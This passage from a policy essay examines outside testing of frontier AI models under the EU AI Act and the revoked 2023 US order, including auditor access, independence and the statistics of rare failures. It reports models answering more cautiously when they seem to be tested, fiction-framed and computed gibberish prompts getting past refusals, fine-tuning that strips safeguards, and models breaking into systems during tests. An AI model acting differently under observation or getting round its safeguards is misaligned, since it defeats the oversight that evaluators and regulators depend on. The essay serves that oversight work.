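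The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, perhaps by leaving a wider safety margin. The code doesn't set the size of that margin or require the developer to wait until an evaluator becomes available. It also doesn't specify what fee or terms the developer must have offered, so the AI Office would have to judge whether a search failed because there were too few evaluators or because the offer was poor.

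### Tern under the code

Suppose Tern's developer signs the code, trains the model from June to September 2027 and plans to launch it in the EU on 10 November. The developer advertises for evaluators from 2 to 27 August and appoints a firm of virologists who have tested other models, along with specialists for the other risks. The final version of Tern is ready on 1 October. The virologists start testing a copy without safeguards on 4 October and finish on 29 October, after 20 business days. The developer then has seven business days before the launch to act on their findings.

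The virologists discover that Tern is good at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which the company hadn't found in its trial with volunteers. The company has to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. It decides that its safeguards are strong enough, launches on time and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. The virologists can't delay the launch, even if they disagree.

The company's biologists have again tested a version six weeks older than the one on sale. The Model Report has to compare scores across versions, so an attentive official should notice the difference. The company also has to report an earlier trial that went worse, because it is relevant to understanding the risk. SB 1047 might have let the company leave that trial out. But if the company breaks the rule by hiding the trial, the virologists probably won't find out, because their job is to test Tern, not to search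 the company's records.

In March 2028 the company launches Tern Mini, a smaller model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It compares the two models on quick benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tern | Tern Mini | Outside evaluators for Tern Mini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64% | 58% | No, if the other conditions also hold |
| Hacking | 66% | 71% | Yes |

The company has to hire hacking experts again, but it can skip the virologists and send the AI Office a justification instead of their report. This is probably fine if the biology benchmark measures the right skills. If the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, it could miss an improvement in troubleshooting experiments, the skill that had worried the virologists.

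### How the duty changed during drafting

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. The first, from November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder, a German technology site. This requirement was broad, but it left open how much testing would be sufficient.

The second draft added detail about what evaluators should get, and companies objected. The industry paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argued that the promised time, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond normal practice, in which developers gave a few chosen assessors access under strict conditions. It called for the code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as rewards for people who report flaws. Industry also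 argued that outside testing should stay voluntary because the Act allowed internal testing.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. One would have required developers to have independent external assessors evaluate a model before release, unless it was safe enough to be exempt. That month, in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for the European think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) described mandatory outside assessment before release as "fiercely contested". They argued that the code had to require it to protect citizens and to give European businesses enough assurance to build on the models.

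The final text kept outside evaluation but moved it from its own commitment to an appendix and narrowed its scope. The third draft had covered assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, while Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations. An outsider assessing the overall risk might question the developer's safeguards or its reasons for going ahead, which an outsider evaluating only the model need not examine.

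The duty therefore became more precise but narrower. It gave evaluators a suggested minimum of 20 business days and a claim to the model version with the fewest safeguards, but it also gave developers clear grounds for not using outside evaluators. Industry didn't get the fully voluntary testing it wanted. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

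Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaigners, welcomed the code's requirement for outside evaluations of some models. WITNESS, a human rights group, regretted that the requirement was not more robust. WITNESS also praised the code for requiring third-party audits of the riskiest models, but the safety chapter requires outside tests rather than audits.

### The Commission's own power to test models

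Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, whether or not the developer has signed the code. The Commission can use this power to check compliance when it lacks enough information, or to investigate systemic risks. American testers at CAISI, by contrast, depend on agreements that developers can decline.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission issues a decision that specifies what access to a model it wants and by when. It can ask for the model's weights, source code and the machines that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

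The Commission normally picks its experts through an open call or from a standing list, and it can directly appoint members of the scientific panel that advises it on AI. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto. When assessing independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out. Commenting on the draft rules in April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called the criteria relevant but too narrow and weak, and asked for stronger ones.

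These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU had postponed only its rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there appears to be a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

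It may not have enough people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible. Pisonero Hernández, reporting for the news service Agence Europe, wrote that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they took outside safety recommendations into account. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that a company that ignores a first request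 will get a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of these requests, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. The requests still rely on developers to describe their own conduct, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation of any model yet.

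### Who signed, and how they have applied the code

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the smaller companies on the list have probably never trained a model large enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed that chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

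Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that it left legal questions unresolved, according to PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign*. Google shared some of these worries, including that the rules might expose trade secrets or slow approvals, but it signed. Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) reports that the EU was then resisting pressure from industry and the United States to delay the rules. Meta's refusal freed it from Appendix 3.5 but not from Article 55 or the Commission's power to test its models.

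There is little public evidence of how signatories have applied the appendix. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's safety measures with what companies already did, but it came out in the month the Commission published the code. That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the outside testing of eight developers' models with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, but four of the eight had not signed the code. Such comparisons also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

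Some outside testing does take place. Irregular's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, might satisfy the appendix for cyberattacks, but not for biological weapons or manipulation. The Model Reports should show whether the requirement was met for each risk, but the public can't read them in full. Even the AI Office had trouble getting information before enforcement began. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an official who said in March that larger developers had been hesitant to share it, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

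The AI Office is also still deciding who counts as an independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question in July, a year after the code came out. The Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and experts from 19 organisations commented on it. Under the proposal, evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". If the Office applies that strictly, a firm that earns most of its income from one developer might not qualify. But the Office says its workshop report gives its current view, which may change.

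### The EU rules and the 2023 order compared

The AI Act requires testing and lets officials demand access to a model. The 2023 order did not clearly do either. The outside evaluation requirement in Appendix 3.5 applies only to developers that sign the code.

| Question | 2023 order (revoked) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test its model? | Unclear; it had to report the tests it ran | Yes, under Article 55 |
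| Must outsiders test the model? | No | Only if the developer has signed the code, with two exemptions |
| Must an outsider check that the developer kept its promises? | No | No |
| Can officials insist on testing the model? | The order gave them no such right | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Who sees the developer's results? | Commerce Department, in confidence | AI Office in full, if the developer has signed; public summary where necessary |
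| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing specified | A signatory can't release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable; the Commission can order changes, and fine breaches |

The code and the executive order both rely heavily on the developer's own account. Under the code, the developer assesses whether its new model is similarly safe, describes its search for evaluators and writes the Model Report. But the AI Office can ask for the model and check that account, while the Commerce Department could only send more questions.

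American developers that sell their models in Europe must follow the Act there, so their US customers may benefit from the same tests. The US government has no automatic right to the results. The AI Office must keep business secrets in the Model Reports confidential, and American officials who want to read a report may have to ask the developer for it.

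## Can outside auditors do the job?

If the 2023 order had made developers hire outside auditors, the audits might have meant little. There were few qualified auditors and no agreed standard, and developers rarely let outsiders do more than type prompts into a model. A clean report could have reassured the public without good reason. Access and funding have improved since then, but standards have lagged. Researchers have also found that some models change their behaviour depending on who seems to be asking.

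### What each kind of access allows

How much an auditor can find out depends on the access the developer gives her. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) describes several kinds. With black-box access, she can send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer can. Grey-box access also shows her part of the model's workings, such as how likely it was to choose each word. With white-box access, she can examine the model's weights, follow its internal calculations and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and tested the model.

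The table applies the three main kinds to Tern, the invented model.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she might find at Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: prompts and answers | Run test questions and try to trick the model | Tern answers a dangerous question if the user presents it as fiction |
| White-box: the model's internals | Calculate attacks, look for hidden knowledge, retrain the model | Tern still has knowledge of viruses that it normally refuses to share |
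| Outside-the-box: documents, data, code and internal results | Check how the developer trained and tested the model | The company tested a version six weeks older than the one on sale |

A tester with black-box access has to guess which change of wording will get past a refusal. A tester with white-box access can use a program to calculate which changes would push the model furthest towards the forbidden answer, and try those first. The prompts the program finds often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

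Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them may remain, and retraining can expose it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples removed a model's safeguards almost entirely. Retraining Tern this way would show an auditor what someone could get out of the model if they stole its weights.

Examining a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from the model's answers alone. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only on the questions she thinks to ask. With white-box access, she can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal calculations. If the program can't do it, the model probably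 isn't using the user's politics to shape its answers. These methods are imperfect, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works.

### Why rare failures are hard to find

Suppose Tern gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 tries on average. The chance that an auditor sees no harmful answer in *n* independent tries is 0.999^*n*. She wants this to be no more than 5%:

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05

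*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

She therefore needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. With 100 tries, her chance is about 10%.

The number of tries needed to find a failure is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a failure that happens once in a million tries takes about three million tries to find. If a person needs a minute to judge each answer, 3,000 answers take 50 hours, while three million take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Another AI model could grade the answers, but someone would have to check its grading. If people had ten million conversations a day with Tern, a one-in-a-million failure would still happen about ten times a day.

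The calculation also holds only if the auditor's prompts resemble what users will type. If only a particular odd phrase triggers the failure, she could try three million ordinary prompts and never see it. Casper and colleagues explain that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave unless the tester makes further assumptions about it.

A result of 3,000 clean answers is still useful if the auditor also reports how many tries she made and what access she had. Without those details, a reader can't tell her result from that of someone who tried ten prompts.

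### More access, and the risk of leaks

Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024, a few months after Biden signed the order, that publicly known outside tests of leading models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users, though a few government institutes had received more.

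The largest change came in autumn 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and a place to work.

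Talking to employees may be the most useful part of this arrangement. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". At Tern, an engineer could tell the auditor in five minutes that the company had tested an old version, while she might need weeks to discover this from the files.

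Developers worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk. A developer could let auditors run their analyses remotely on its servers, without being able to copy the model. It could also give them a mock model to practise on and then run their finished tests on the real one. For the most sensitive work, auditors could use a secure room at the company. As a precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites.

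Attackers do target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

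These incidents are a good reason to keep a model's weights on the developer's machines, but a weaker reason to keep auditors out. Developers already share secrets with employees whom rivals regularly try to hire, and Casper and colleagues think employees may pose a greater risk than auditors of passing know-how to a competitor.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company?

Financial auditing has the longest record to learn from, including some major failures. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001, and Wirecard, a German payments company, in 2020. Auditors had approved both companies' accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues cite both as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and created a public board to oversee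 auditors. Brundage and colleagues say auditors still struggle with such conflicts, and with a focus on procedure that can lead them to miss larger problems.

Letting companies check themselves has also gone badly. Brundage and colleagues point to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They blame excessive self-certification and deference to the manufacturer, which let commercial pressure override safety concerns. The two histories support outside audits, but only with strict rules for the auditors.

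The AI Now Institute worries that relying on audits can strengthen the largest companies. A large developer can afford the auditors, help write the standard, and then show a clean report to any regulator or court that questions its conduct. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This danger is greatest if an audit replaces other rules or shields a company from lawsuits. Adding an audit to the 2023 order's reporting requirement would have carried less of this risk, because officials could still have asked their own questions.

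Evaluators of frontier models differ in whether they accept donations from AI company employees. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies. AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, has accepted donations from staff at leading AI companies, according to The Decoder.

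Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Illinois law, too, lets a developer choose and pay its auditor. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. American accountants face limits on selling other services to a company whose books they audit.

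Refusing a developer's money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

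METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, most clearly over the August 2026 risk report, so its social ties have not silenced it. Anthropic's power to end METR's access is harder to dismiss as a concern, because readers couldn't tell if an evaluator had softened a report to keep its access.

Working inside the company could make this worse. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also wants auditors to have access to people. Moving auditors to a different company every few months might give them that access while keeping them independent, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

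The terms of publication have improved but still favour the developer. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions. It can still require redactions of sensitive material, though Amodei has said it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since some details would help attackers. But METR had to publish its November study of Anthropic without most of its best evidence, so the right to publish conclusions may not extend to the evidence for them.

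A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fee on all developers, which would stop a company from choosing a friendly one. The president could not have imposed such a fee by executive order, because the power to tax belongs to Congress.

### Who could do the work?

Only a few organisations have tested unreleased frontier models in any depth. They include the American and British government institutes, METR, and specialists such as the security firm Irregular. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

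METR, one of the best-known outside auditors, is still small, with 27 technical staff listed on its website. Placing a team of six at each of the five companies above California's thresholds in 2025 would take 30 people with a wide range of skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors can't examine work that none of them understands.

Money has become less of a problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. AVERI had raised $7.5 million and was aiming for $13 million, to cover 14 staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This investment could train many new auditors, but if most of them depend on one developer for their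 income, the supply of independent auditors will grow much more slowly.

The field was far smaller when Biden signed the order. METR was still part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and was called ARC Evals until December 2023. The British and American institutes were only just starting. If the order had required a full outside audit of every leading developer in early 2024, the field would have lacked most of the auditors needed.

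### What would they audit against?

Frontier AI still has no equivalent of the detailed rules for company accounts. Anthropic said in its announcement about Accenture that there were "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science of auditing is less advanced than discussions of it suggest. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model behave well or only taught it to pass those tests.

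Her objection applies mainly to judging whether a model is safe, and much less to compliance audits. But compliance audits cover only what the rules mention. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They found that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covered such harms.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but less so at the higher levels, where they also examine more of the organisation.

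- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI in general.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

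Suppose Tern's makers ran an earlier trial that went worse and left it out of their report. A level 1 auditor might never hear of it. A level 2 auditor would be more likely to discover it, because she would see more internal records and could compare them with the report. Only a level 4 auditor could assure readers that the company had not deliberately hidden such a trial.

The scale would make it harder for a company to present a light review as a thorough one. But it only describes how closely the auditor looked, so a model could receive a high-level audit and still be dangerous. The scale also shows how undeveloped auditing still was in 2023. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, among the first level 1 audits.

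Brundage and colleagues warn that even a good audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. They want each report to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If Tern's report lapsed whenever the company retrained the model, nobody could use a test of the old version to vouch for the new one.

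They would leave most of the auditing to private firms and have a public body oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. In their view, governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Splitting the work would also keep any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI.

### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

Some of the most useful outside tests may come from researchers who have no contract with the developer. They can choose their own questions, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued if they try to bypass a model's safeguards.

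*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people for research done in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). The paper cites a news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared a lawsuit from its owner, Elon Musk.

Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but only for researchers who follow established good practice. Without such a requirement, a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research.

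The 2023 order could have helped a little by asking the Justice Department for a policy on AI research like the one it issued in 2022, which told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. But companies could still have sued researchers or closed their accounts. Safe harbours also can't replace audits, because an uninvited researcher usually has only black-box access to a model that is already on sale.

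### Models that notice who is testing them

A test is a poor guide to a model's normal behaviour if the model acts differently when tested. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported an experiment on a closely related problem, in which its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

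The developer's own staff are therefore among the testers most likely to get unusually careful answers, and an outside auditor who identifies herself might get them too. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is "no longer visible" in newer models and the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

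Even partial recognition can ruin the arithmetic of rare failures. Suppose Tern gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 real conversations, but recognises 90% of test conversations and always behaves well in them. Its failure rate under test falls to one in 10,000. The auditor's 3,000 tries now have a

1 − 0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.26

or 26% chance of showing the failure, down from 95%. She would need about 30,000 tries to get back to 95%. If Tern recognised every test, no number of tries would be enough.

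Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, for example by reviewing real conversations. Steinhardt doubts that random samples are enough, because they don't help people anticipate new problems. Sampling real conversations also raises concerns about users' privacy.

White-box access might help here. An auditor could adapt the method for detecting political pandering by training a program on the model's internal calculations to tell tests from real conversations. If the program failed, she would have some evidence that the model couldn't tell them apart either. If it succeeded, she would have reason to distrust the test results, though she still wouldn't know how the model behaves in real use.

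A model can behave better when it is being tested, but this weakens a developer's tests as much as an outsider's, so it is no reason to prefer the developer's. If anything, it makes compliance audits more valuable, because auditors can still check the company's records to see which tests it ran and which results it left out.

### What auditors could have done under the order

Outside auditors could have done some useful work in 2024, but nobody could have certified that a frontier model was safe, and nobody can now. Independent tests for particular dangers were possible on a small scale, as the American and British institutes showed that autumn. Checking a developer's report against its own records was easier still, because it depended more on access to files and staff than on new science.

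| Problem | In 2023 | By late 2026 | What an order could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly black-box | Much deeper in a few cases, usually by agreement | Send officials to inspect test records; a right to run the model was legally doubtful |
| Independence | Developers chose the testers and could end their access | Largely unchanged, though some evaluators refuse company money | Use public inspectors, and make developers disclose who tested and on what terms |
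| Supply of auditors | Very small | Better funded, still short of experts | Start training officials, within existing budgets |
| Standards | None agreed | Several proposals, none settled | Set out what a basic check of records should cover |
| Legal risk to researchers | Unclear | Safe harbours still under discussion | Limit federal prosecutions, but not private lawsuits |
| Models that recognise tests | Little evidence | Evidence in frontier models, no reliable remedy | Direct agencies to study it |

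The shortage of auditors would also have mattered less than it seems, because the Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Its officials could have started with the companies training the largest models. Two or three inspectors at each could have checked the records, though they could not have judged every danger.
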